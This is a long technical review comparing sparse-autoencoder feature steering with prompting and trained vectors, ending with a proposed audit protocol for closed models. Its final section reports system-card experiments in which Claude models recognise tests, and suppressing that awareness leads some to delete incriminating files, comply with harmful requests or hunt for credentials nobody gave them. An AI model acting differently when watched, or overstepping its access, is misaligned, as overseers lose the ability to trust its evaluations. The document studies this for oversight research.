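The way *AxBench* chose steering strengths may also understate how well the weaker methods perform. If 12% of a method's answers score above zero, then at any one strength, all five answers used to make the choice will score zero about half the time. A single lucky answer can then decide which strength the method uses in the final test. This hurts SAE features and difference-in-means much more than prompting, which has no strength to choose. Jørgensen and Hansen describe *AxBench* as using one strength for all features,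 but it chose one for each concept. Their own procedure differs mainly in using 20 answers per strength instead of five, which makes the choice less noisy.

*AxBench* steered additively in its main comparison and tested clamping separately. Clamping averaged 0.088, about half the score of adding. This gap is surprising because the two operations differ only where the feature is already active. Either many of the chosen features were often active, or the two implementations differed in some other way. Running both with the same strength and random seed on a prompt where the feature stays at zero would help distinguish these explanations, because the outputs should match if the implementations are otherwise the same.

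### Detecting a concept and steering toward it

The benchmark also measured how well each method detects a concept in text. A feature's or vector's score for a text is its highest activation on any token. Detection is measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. Some texts without the concept were deliberately difficult because they used related words in another sense.

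| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature picked using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Even a classifier that only counts words recognized the concepts better than the labeled SAE features did. However, a feature could have a detection score of 0.695 without responding to the wrong things. If it were active in 39% of the texts with the concept and in none of the others, it would get that score because most comparisons would be ties at zero. Such a feature would reliably indicate the concept whenever it was active, but its label would be too broad.

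Good detection also doesn't guarantee good steering. The clearest example is the linear classifier, which has nearly the best detection score in the table but the worst steering score. To see how this can happen, suppose the activation vector is $(c + n, n)$, where $c$ is the concept and $n$ is unrelated noise. A good classifier uses the weights $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second entry removes the noise and leaves $c$. But steering along $(1, -1)$ also pushes down the second entry, which has nothing to do with the concept. The difference between the averages is $(1, 0)$, which is the right direction for steering.

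Jørgensen and Hansen give the same reason for treating an SAE feature's decoder direction, not its encoder weights, as the representation of the concept. Using the decoder avoids this mistake, so the poor steering scores of SAE features must have other causes. Using the training texts to pick a different feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 and left steering essentially unchanged.

### Anthropic's comparison on Claude

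Anthropic ran a small prompting comparison in its October 2024 study of 29 features. The team wrote five short descriptions of a person's views on abortion and five on immigration. One begins, "You are strongly against abortion in all circumstances." They put these descriptions in Claude 3 Sonnet's prompt and asked it the multiple-choice questions on both topics. Durmus reports the results in the study's appendix.

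| View in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.1% | 40.9% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings about abortion | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.5% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.1% | 48.5% |
| Strongly for immigration | 38.7% | 6.4% |
| Generally for immigration | 29.6% | 4.3% |
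| Balanced view of immigration | 50.7% | 24.2% |
| Cautious about immigration | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| Strongly against immigration | 51.0% | 55.2% |

Changing the abortion prompt from "generally for" to "generally against" moved answers about abortion by 70 points and answers about immigration by 35, or 50% as much. Steering the anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 moved them by 50 and 22 points, or 43% as much, so the two methods were about equally specific in this case. Anthropic concludes that prompting had sensitivity and specificity "comparable to feature steering", and calls this surprising and based on limited experiments.

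Prompting was clearly more effective than feature steering at changing answers on immigration. The prompts moved them by up to 51 points, whereas steering the feature for immigrants taking jobs moved them by 3.9.

The prompts also had unexpected effects. The strongest statement in favor of abortion rights produced far more anti-immigration answers than the moderate one, and the strongest statement against abortion produced fewer anti-abortion answers than the moderate one. Three of the immigration prompts left abortion answers within two percentage points of 50%, which could mean the model was choosing at random on a topic the prompt didn't mention.

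A prompt about abortion also shifts the model's answers about immigration, so the model probably associates the two views itself. If only steering the feature had produced this off-target effect, the likely cause would have been the dictionary or the size of the intervention. Anthropic reported no MMLU scores for the prompted model, so the two methods cannot be compared on general ability.

### Newer models and methods

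The gap between prompting and steering has narrowed since *AxBench*, mostly because researchers have trained better vectors. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the steering test on Gemma 2 and extended it to the 12 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 3. Its training method, RePS, uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. RePS trains the vector so that adding it makes the response with the concept more likely relative to the other, and removing its direction from the activations has the opposite effect.

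| Model and layer | Prompt | One vector, RePS | LoRA, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.798 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.793 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.631 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 | 0.633 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | 1.230 | 0.950 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | 1.269 | 0.982 |

On the smallest model, some trained interventions beat the prompt. From 9 billion parameters upward, prompting scored highest in every comparison, and the best single vector reached 82% to 83% of prompting's score. The Gemma 3 tests used a different set of 100 concepts and answers of up to 768 tokens, so their higher scores don't show that larger models are easier to steer. Wu and colleagues did not test SAE features on Gemma 3, so the table cannot show whether newer dictionaries have caught up.

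They also tested suppression, which makes prompting a relevant baseline for ablation and negative clamping. They rewrote the instructions to draw out a concept, then either told the model to avoid it or steered with a negative strength. They reversed the concept grade, so leaving the concept out earned a 2. Prompting again did better on every model, scoring 1.258 on the largest against 1.031 for the RePS vector. Steering worked better when users tried to talk the model out of its instructions, because the vector is not an instruction in the prompt that a user can tell the model to ignore.

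SAE features have had mixed results in newer work. Jørgensen and Hansen brought them close to LoRA's *AxBench* score by choosing and labeling features differently, but the features still scored below prompting. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses *AxBench* grades to test steering toward the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning tasks. Its method did best on five of the six. On "Understand", it scored 0.950, against 0.752 for a vector made from contrasting examples. But a "dense" variant scored 0.907, so most of that gain may come from the optimization rather than the sparse features. The method also searches for a new intervention instead of clamping a labeled feature, so its results provide little evidence about the kind of steering Anthropic demonstrated.

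Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found that feature steering substantially reduced a model's performance even when it controlled the target behavior. *Mind the coherence gap*, which compares Goodfire's automatic feature steering on Llama with ordinary prompts, also reports serious difficulty keeping the text coherent. Grading only the target behavior could therefore make steering look competitive even when it makes the answers much less useful.

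### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen write that the prompt baseline "can seem unfair", because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions but not to respond sensibly to a large vector added to its middle layers.

Whether it matters that prompting outperforms feature steering depends on the claim. If the claim is that steering is a useful way to change a chatbot's behavior, the comparison is fair, because the model can already follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that prompting is undeniably important for most practical applications. If the claim is that a feature represents a concept, the better performance of prompting is no evidence against it, because a feature can control a behavior even when prompting is an easier way to change it.

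The objection also can't explain why SAE features lost to difference-in-means and ReFT-r1, since both also add a vector that the developers never prepared the model for. Defenders of SAEs also complain that these two methods use labeled examples. Anthropic's October study did not test activation steering, but it notes that the method "requires hand-labeled examples" while feature steering does not.

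In *AxBench*, however, GPT-4o mini wrote the examples from a short description of the concept, so nobody had to label them by hand, and 144 texts is far less data than it takes to train an SAE's dictionary. *AxBench* also released collections of ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means vectors as large as an SAE's dictionary, which weakens the argument that supervised methods can't cover many concepts.

A better argument for SAEs is that they can suggest concepts that researchers have not thought of and so could not write examples of. OpenAI's researchers knew that GPT-4o had become misaligned, but they did not need to guess that a "toxic persona" was involved, because they found that candidate in the dictionary. *AxBench* cannot measure this advantage because all its concepts came from SAE labels, so the rival methods were given concepts that the dictionary had already identified. Even so, once the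 dictionary has suggested a concept, an operator could generate examples of it and steer with a ReFT-r1 vector instead.

SAE labels also affect the comparison because a supervised vector learns whatever the label describes, while an SAE feature's effect is fixed before anyone labels it. For example, the Llama feature labeled "Morocco" responds to the letters "mor". A vector trained on examples written from that label would represent the country and probably score well. The SAE feature would get a zero for the concept, even if it changed the spelling of the output exactly as its activations suggest. This penalty is fair if operators have to choose features by their labels, but unfair as a measure of how well the features themselves can steer. *AxBench* does not separate these two cases.

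Jørgensen and Hansen also checked whether the judge, GPT-4o mini, favored some methods. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates graded steered answers and tended to be somewhat more generous than the judge on some of the scores. The trial gave no clear evidence that the judge treated one method worse than another, though it was too small to rule this out. They found that some answers about the right topic, or a closely related one, still got a zero for the concept. Such mistakes matter more for SAE features than for prompts, because a prompted model usually names the concept outright.

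The remaining objection is that a prompt cannot show what a feature does inside the model. Jørgensen and Hansen consider steering a causal experiment, so a successful result supports the feature's label in a way that correlation with a dataset cannot. They think the damage steering does to the model makes it less useful in production but no less valuable for research. That is a good reason to keep running steering experiments even when a prompt works better. Simple vectors still belong in the comparison, because steering with a direction made from examples also causally tests where the model represents a concept. If that direction produces the target effect at a given layer and the SAE feature does not, the model can use the concept at that layer, but the feature is a poor way to control it.

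Prompts can also help test a feature if the experimenter records activations while the prompted model writes. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as an intervention on the model's activations and trains steering methods to imitate it. Prompt interventions vary in strength from token to token, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token. That may be one reason prompts do less damage. For example, a model told to mention the Eiffel Tower in a recipe can leave most of the recipe unchanged.

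The same approach would work for a single SAE feature. The experimenter would tell the model to mention the tower and record the feature's activation just before each mention. If the feature becomes active there and zeroing it makes the mentions rarer, the model was using the feature to follow the instruction. If the model keeps mentioning the tower while the feature stays at zero, it can follow the instruction without that feature.

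## How much the result depends on choosing the feature

A steered feature may score worse than a prompt or a simple vector because steering works poorly or because the experimenter picked the wrong feature. The second cause is easy to miss because experimenters mostly choose features by their labels, which describe what activates a feature rather than what it makes the model write. Several of Llama's coffee features, for example, had misleading labels. *AxBench* also chose its features by label, so its low scores for SAE features may partly reflect bad labels.

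### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give every feature two scores, one for how it relates to the text the model reads and one for how it affects the text the model writes. Both scores use a list of the 20 tokens that the feature's direction would favor if one skipped the remaining layers. These are the tokens with the highest values in

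$$W_U^\top\, \mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

where LN is the model's final normalization and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a vector into one logit per token.

For the **input score**, they take the most strongly activating token from each of 20 to 100 passages that strongly activate the feature. The score is the share of those tokens that are on the feature's list.

The **output score** requires steering. They run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature turned up strongly, and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, then

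$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a rank of 1,000 lowers $P$ by only 0.4%. In practice, the output score is roughly the probability the steered model assigns to the best-ranked token on the list. Computing it takes about six seconds per feature.

Two features of Gemma 2 2B show the difference. A layer 8 feature that activates on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues steered strongly with it, the model repeated "school", as if predicting the word after "primary". A layer 22 feature for hair has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When they steered with it at a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw a" with a description of a girl whose hair was a mess.

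Features with high output scores steer better, probably because they directly promote the words the experimenter is looking for. A feature with a high input score mainly reflects what the model has just read, so turning it up produces whatever usually follows that text.

In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) give another example, which they describe as cherry-picked. The feature activates on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it makes the model write the digits of years. Counting mentions of months would make this feature look useless, although its effect is easy to explain.

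Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between. Anthropic and most of the reruns steered near the middle, where the output score may miss useful features. For example, the list for Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature includes "lump" and "stalk". Steering toward the tower would not make those words likely, so the feature would probably get an output score near zero and be filtered out even though it works. A feature with a low output score may still be able to steer the model, since its effect may depend on later layers.

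### How far filtering closes the gap

To test the output score, Arad and colleagues generated 20 tokens after each of 50 neutral openings and counted how many were on the feature's list. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is nearly circular because the output score measures how likely the listed tokens become, and the test counts those same tokens.

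Their rerun of *AxBench* is more independent because a judge grades the answers against the concept. It covers 1,000 concept-feature pairs from two layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

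Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered scores with *AxBench*'s published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. The strictest filter raised their own unfiltered steering scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the improvement comes from other differences between the two experiments.

Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain why their scores were higher than those in *AxBench* even before filtering. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o mini. They also calculated the overall score differently. *AxBench* takes the harmonic mean of the grades for each answer and then averages the results, while Arad and colleagues average each grade over a concept's five test answers and then take the harmonic mean. Their method never gives a lower score than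 the *AxBench* method, and it can give a much higher one, as with Louapre's Eiffel Tower answers (about 1.0 instead of 0.44).

The comparison with supervised methods has the same problem, because those methods' scores come from *AxBench*, with its own judge and stricter formula. Arad and colleagues report that filtered features beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and reach 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20. That percentage is consistent with using LoRA's score of 0.602 as the baseline, but ReFT-r1 scored 0.630, and relative to that score the result would be 87%.

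The filter also changes which concepts are scored. *AxBench* scored the supervised methods on all 500 concepts per layer, but the filtered SAE score covers only concepts whose feature passed. Arad and colleagues don't state how many passed. If these are mostly single words, they may be easier for every method. A fair comparison would score ReFT-r1 and prompting on the same concepts with the same judge. Even without this correction, prompting's published score of about 1.07 is roughly twice the best filtered score.

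The output score may not be the best filter either. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selects features by how much steering changes the model's confidence in its next-token predictions. In all three models tested, this worked better than selecting the same number of features by output score.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen replied to *AxBench* by replacing the labels as well. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and physics, where users tag their own questions. Their procedure for Gemma 2 9B has four steps:

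1. Run the posts through the model and record, for every feature, the share of each post's tokens on which it is active.
2. Treat the feature as a detector that predicts a tag whenever this share exceeds a threshold, and score its predictions against the users' tags. Try thresholds from 5% to 95% and keep the best.
3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001.
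4. Keep the 50 best pairs of a feature and a tag.

The score in step 2 is a calibrated version of F1, a common measure of a detector's accuracy. If $TP$ is the number of posts where the detector correctly predicts the tag, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses, then

$$F1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}\,FP + FN}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of posts that have the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a share the experimenter chooses. Ordinary F1 depends on how common a tag is. The calibration removes this dependence by scoring every tag as if its share were $\pi_0$.

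Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which penalizes false alarms heavily. For example, if 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", each false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss.

| Made-up feature | Baseball posts detected | False alarms | Ordinary F1 | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 60 of 100 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Narrow | 30 of 100 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Ordinary F1 ranks the broad feature, which might represent sports in general, above the narrow one, and calibrated F1 reverses the order. The narrow feature is probably the better choice for steering, since turning up a general sports feature could make the model write about tennis when the target is another sport.

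They then clamped each feature to 20 values from 100 to 575 and generated 20 answers at each, or 400 answers per feature. They repeatedly chose the value that did best on three-quarters of the answers and scored that value on the rest.

With tags from several forums, the features scored about as high as *AxBench*'s LoRA baseline. According to the paper's subtitle, sparse autoencoders "*can* outperform simple baselines", but its text describes steering as "still not fully competitive with prompting". On the concept grade alone, the gap to prompting mostly closed, so most of the remaining deficit must come from the fluency and instruction grades. Those grades measure damage to the answer rather than a wrong choice of feature.

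Jørgensen and Hansen's selected features steered better than randomly chosen ones even when both had their original Neuronpedia labels. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. This seems to contradict the results above, but Arad and colleagues also got only modest gains at a threshold of 0.001. Their largest gain, at layer 20, required a threshold of 0.1.

Better feature selection did not make steering work well on every model. Jørgensen and Hansen tried the same approach on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using Llama Scope dictionaries, and could not steer the model well. The disappointing reruns on that model may therefore have causes other than a careless choice of feature.

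### Does this answer AxBench's question?

*AxBench* starts with a concept and measures how well each method can steer toward it. Jørgensen and Hansen start with all the features and tags and keep the pairs that match best. Their approach instead tests whether a dictionary contains some features that steer well and whether one can find them.

An operator who needs one particular concept should expect a score closer to the average for all concepts than to the average for the selected ones. Suppose a forum has 500 tags. The best feature scores 0.6 for 50 of them and 0.1 for each of the other 450. The average is 0.6 if only those 50 tags are selected, but 0.15 for all 500.

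*AxBench* provides some evidence that discarding concepts matters. Its attempt to pick better features kept every concept, and it improved detection but not steering. The two experiments differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that dropping poorly matched concepts produced the gain in the other experiment. One could test this by steering with the best-matching feature for every tag, including tags outside the top 50.

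The Stack Exchange tags may also be easier concepts than the Neuronpedia labels. Jørgensen and Hansen found that prompting scored higher with the tags, possibly because the model handles simpler labels better. They took the LoRA score from *AxBench* instead of training LoRA on the tags. If LoRA also does better on simple concepts, the features still score below it.

However, keeping only well-matched pairs is a reasonable way to test whether features have the effects that accurate labels predict, because features aren't penalized for wrong labels. Results from either approach would be more informative if papers reported both the share of concepts with a usable feature and the average score for those concepts.

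Choosing a strength for each feature is also legitimate, because features differ in the strength they need to change behavior. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that a feature whose direction has many close neighbors in the dictionary can change behavior at a much lower strength than an isolated one. Using a single strength for all features would therefore favor some of them for reasons unrelated to their labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also use cross-validation, which avoids the worst bias, that of reporting the best of 20 strengths on the same answers used to choose it. However, the tuning makes steering more work.

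Tuning the selection rule itself could introduce a different bias. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted $\pi_0$ and the minimum number of posts based on how well the selected features steered. They did this only at layer 32 and with seven forums, which left layer 17 and the other four forums for an independent test.

The judge's mistaken zeros for the concept probably explain little of the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen give four examples of these zeros. In one, a "cavalry" feature led the model to explain that "the horse is ready to eat" means the animal is hungry. A higher concept grade would raise that answer's overall score, but not the scores of the other three, because each of them also got a zero for fluency or for following the instruction.

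The judge can also give scores that are too high. One prompt was a request for names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school. With a dinosaur feature turned up, the model suggested names like "Jurassic Jigs" and "Fossil Hunters", and the judge gave the response full marks for following the instruction.

### Building a vector from measured effects

Chalnev and colleagues proposed another solution in 2024, before *AxBench*. They constructed a new direction and used the dictionary only to measure its effect, instead of searching for a feature whose direction had the right effect.

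They first steer Gemma 2 2B with some vector at layer 12 and generate many short texts. They run these texts back through the model without steering, record the average activation of every feature at layer 12, and subtract the averages for unsteered texts. The result shows which features the steered model's writing activates more than usual. They repeat this for 50,000 vectors $x$ and fit a linear formula that predicts the effects $y$:

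$$\hat{y} = xM + b$$

To steer toward feature $j$, they use the vector

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|}$$

and rescale it to length one. $M_j$ is the column of $M$ for the target feature, so it points in the direction that should raise that feature's activation most. The second term counteracts $b$, the part of the predicted effect that is the same for every steering vector.

The training data penalizes side effects indirectly, although the formula doesn't do so explicitly. Chalnev and colleagues scaled each of the 50,000 vectors until it worsened the model's predictions by a fixed amount. A vector that disturbs many features reaches that limit while it is still small, so its measured effect on the target is small too.

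They tested the method on nine topics, such as London, weddings and anger. GPT-4o mini rated the texts for topic and coherence, and the score is the product of the two ratings, scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives the averages at each method's best strength.

| Model | SAE feature | Difference-in-means | Targeted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.129 | 0.217 | 0.360 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.338 |

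For London in the smaller model, the feature's own direction scored 0.006 and the targeted vector scored 0.538. The dictionary had a feature that could recognize London in text, but its direction was nearly useless for steering the model to write about London. A rerun that steered only with the feature's own direction would have missed the difference between the two.

The advantage was less consistent in the larger model, where difference-in-means did better on four of the nine topics. Part of the gain may also be an artifact of the ratings. Steering with only the second term of the formula raised the coherence rating above that of unsteered text and put proper nouns into almost every text. Chalnev and colleagues suggest that the judge may have rated texts with proper nouns as more coherent. They did not compare their method with prompting.

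Later work took other approaches to the problem. In 2025, Arad and colleagues selected among features without changing their directions. In 2026, Duan and *Look Before You Steer* tried to predict how features would behave before steering with them. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) instead compared steering at strengths that change the output distribution by the same amount.

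### Correlation and measured effects

Researchers also choose features by how closely their activations track a behavior across many prompts. This method has the same weakness as trusting a label, though it looks more rigorous. In both cases, the experimenter only observes the feature and never changes it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a simple example in which two quantities inside a model are always equal, but only the second affects the answer. Regressing the answer on the first quantity gives a slope of 1, but changing that quantity alone has no effect on the answer.

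They tested how much this matters in practice on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For each task, they regressed the log-probability of the right answer on each feature and picked the ten features with the largest coefficients. They then steered slightly with each feature at the last token of new prompts and measured the actual change per unit of steering.

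The median coefficient was about 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effect, depending on the model. The coefficient and the measured effect had opposite signs for 21% to 50% of feature-task pairs.

Noise explains part of both results. With so few prompts per comparison, a regression can produce a large coefficient by chance. In simulations by Guo and colleagues where the true coefficient equaled the true effect, noise alone made the estimates about 30 to 100 times too large. The observed gap is four to five times larger than that, so it is real, but 400 exaggerates it. Noise alone would also produce opposite signs in 48% to 49% of pairs, so the range of 21% to 50% is not evidence of a systematic reversal. Better evidence comes from the 80 pairs where both numbers clearly differed from zero. Of these, 22 had opposite signs.

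An estimate from gradients, using the same first-order formula as Anthropic's attribution, did much better. For these small steps, it had the right sign for all 380 pairs and almost exactly the right size, but it became less reliable as the steering got stronger. Guo and colleagues compared three ways of picking the feature with the largest steering effect from a list of candidates, in 28 combinations of a model and a task. One is an importance test that uses only activations and answers. Picking at random would succeed in about 3.3 of the 28 combinations.

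| Candidates ranked by | One standard deviation | 1× maximum activation | 5× maximum activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance test | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Regression coefficient | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient estimate | 28 | 16 | 5 |

Anthropic often steered at five to ten times the maximum. At five times, even the gradient estimate was barely better than chance, so finding the best feature at that strength requires steering with the candidates and comparing the results. These tests only measure the probability of a known answer, and the ranking could differ for open-ended text.

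The choice of features matters for ablation too. Guo and colleagues zeroed up to ten features on new prompts. Zeroing features chosen by gradient estimates changed the answer's log-probability by 0.3 to 2.2 standard deviations on average, while zeroing those chosen by regression coefficients changed it by less than 0.03. Many of the features chosen by regression were probably inactive on the new prompts. Someone who tested only those features might have concluded that ablation doesn't work.

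### What a rerun should disclose about selection

A failed rerun is weak evidence against a reported effect if the experimenter tried only a few features. In the experiments by Vetter and colleagues, about 20% of the features that looked relevant caused misalignment. At that rate, a single such feature would fail 80% of the time even though steering works, and an experimenter would have to try 14 independent features to bring the chance that all of them fail below 5%. For Llama, where the rate was 12%, it would take 24.

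Trying many candidate features makes a false success more likely. If a useless feature has a 5% chance of passing a noisy test, the chance that at least one of 30 useless features passes is 79%. The solution is to retest the selected feature, at the chosen strength, on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

Readers can make neither correction unless the report of the rerun gives the number of candidate features, the layers and dictionaries they came from, and how the experimenter found them. Louapre reported this for his Eiffel Tower features, although he published a full sweep of steering strengths for only one of them.

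The selection rule should be specific enough for someone else to apply it and get the same features. "The highest output score among features with 'coffee' in the label" meets this standard, unlike "we chose a relevant feature." Anyone rerunning the experiment who changes the rule after seeing steered text should report the change and identify the prompts involved. Guo and colleagues similarly list which analyses they planned in advance and which they added after seeing their aggregate results.

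The results for rejected features should also be available, at least as a table of the grades at each strength tried. The table would show whether the chosen feature was typical or a rare exception, and would let others test a different selection rule without repeating the steering. A concept with no suitable feature should stay in the table as a failure, because an operator who needed that concept could not have steered toward it.

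## How an auditor could rerun a result on a closed model

Anthropic now uses steering to support claims about particular closed models in its system cards, which describe each new model's abilities and safety tests. To check such a claim, an auditor must rerun the experiment on the model itself, which requires the developer's cooperation.

### Steering experiments in system cards

Many of these experiments concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in real use, so Anthropic steers against vectors that seem to represent this recognition and checks whether the model's behavior gets worse.

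Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives the most detailed example. The team trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and chose ten features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". It also made four vectors from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". It then steered against each of the 14 vectors at every token on 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence.

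Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took the unethical action, and in over 80% of the scenarios it remarked that it might be in a test. Steering against any of the 14 vectors made such remarks rarer. With some vectors, the model also took the unethical action, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. Steering with ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length, produced no unethical actions. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering, so Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains only part of the newer model's improvement.

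The effect varied between tests. Steering produced at most a few unethical actions on 50 research sabotage prompts and none on a financial crimes test. The reason for the misbehavior is unclear. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that steering may have stopped the model from considering the ethics, or may have degraded its reasoning.

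For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic steered only with vectors from contrasting prompts. It used a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average vector length in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength that kept broken outputs negligible. This strength is not comparable to 0.1 at a single layer, because Anthropic steered at every layer and the additions accumulate in the residual stream. In a model with 50 layers, 50 additions of 0.1 in the same direction would sum to 5 times the average length in the middle layer.

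One of the four Opus 4.6 vectors moderately increased misbehavior in simulated conversations, mostly by making the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Rates of blackmail and sabotage in tests stayed near zero. Anthropic also used another model to check the steered activations for signs of evaluation awareness. There were fewer signs than without steering, but still many, so steering had only partly suppressed this awareness.

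Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with three vectors, all of which moderately increased misbehavior. In a separate experiment, Anthropic steered an SAE feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" while the model was searching a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it. Turning the feature down made the model do its task by ordinary means. The search also stopped when the feature was turned up, because the model declared the task unsafe and refused. In some other scenarios, moderate positive steering made misbehavior more common and stronger steering made it rarer.

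The question still applies to newer models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behavior so far.

No outside party seems to have published a rerun of any of these experiments. Peiris (2026) proposes a check on another part of the Mythos Preview card, which uses both "emotion vectors" and SAE features. The emotion vectors may track internal states that drive the model's behavior, or they may only give a simplified view of how the model represents its situation. Peiris argues that applying both tools to the same episodes, such as those where the model concealed its actions, could distinguish these explanations, but only Anthropic has the activations needed to do this. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project similar to the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, but on models trained to act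 differently in tests.

### What the developer would have to supply

The protocol below is a proposal that nobody appears to have tried in full on a closed model. Most of its parts come from experiments on open models or from Anthropic's own controls.

1. The developer supplies the exact settings of the original experiment.
2. The auditor fixes the prompts, the scores and the success rule, and deposits them with a third party.
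3. The auditor runs the unsteered model, then the model at the reported strength.
4. The auditor runs the controls at the same strength.
5. The auditor sweeps the strength around the reported value.
6. The auditor applies the success rule and publishes every condition, including the failures.

The table compares the settings needed for step 1 with what Anthropic disclosed about the SAE features in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment.

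| What the auditor needs | What the Sonnet 4.5 card gives |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model | The final version and an unspecified earlier one |
| Identity of the feature | Labels for all ten features, ID numbers for four |
| Direction of the feature | Not given |
| Maximum activation | Not given |
| Typical length of the activation vector | Not given |
| Layer | "Middle layer" |
| Token positions | Every token |
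| Operation and strength | Steering against the direction, at an unstated multiple of the average vector length |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0 for the 100 scenarios |

If the developer clamps the feature instead of adding a fixed vector, the auditor also needs the feature's encoder weights and bias. With the maximum activation and the typical vector length, the auditor can convert between the units different papers use. The developer should also disclose how it chose the feature and how many others it tried.

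An auditor who steers the released model could get a different result from the developer even if neither makes a mistake, because the developer may have used an earlier version. Anthropic ran its Mythos Preview experiments on early versions of the model and found that the effects of individual features often changed during later training. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was also more sensitive to steering than the final one.

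Before the main test, the auditor can check the setup by confirming that steering at strength zero gives the same output as the ordinary model and that the feature activates on the passages the developer published for it. The second check requires the real tokenizer, because Templeton and colleagues used a simplified one in their paper.

### Fixing the rules in advance

The auditor should use the developer's original prompts and an equal number of new ones. Anthropic chose its steering strengths for Sonnet 4.5 to produce the largest visible effect without serious damage, so its figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works. Its 100 scenarios also closely resembled ones it had used to train the model. This similarity could explain part of the unsteered model's perfect record, and the auditor could measure how much by testing scenarios written by someone else.

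The scores should cover the target effect, coherence and at least one ability that steering should not affect. When Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 against evaluation awareness, its accuracy on a test of practical biology knowledge did not change significantly. A test like this helps to show whether a steered model misbehaves because its evaluation awareness is lower or because its reasoning is impaired. It works best if it is about as demanding as the scenarios used to measure misbehavior.

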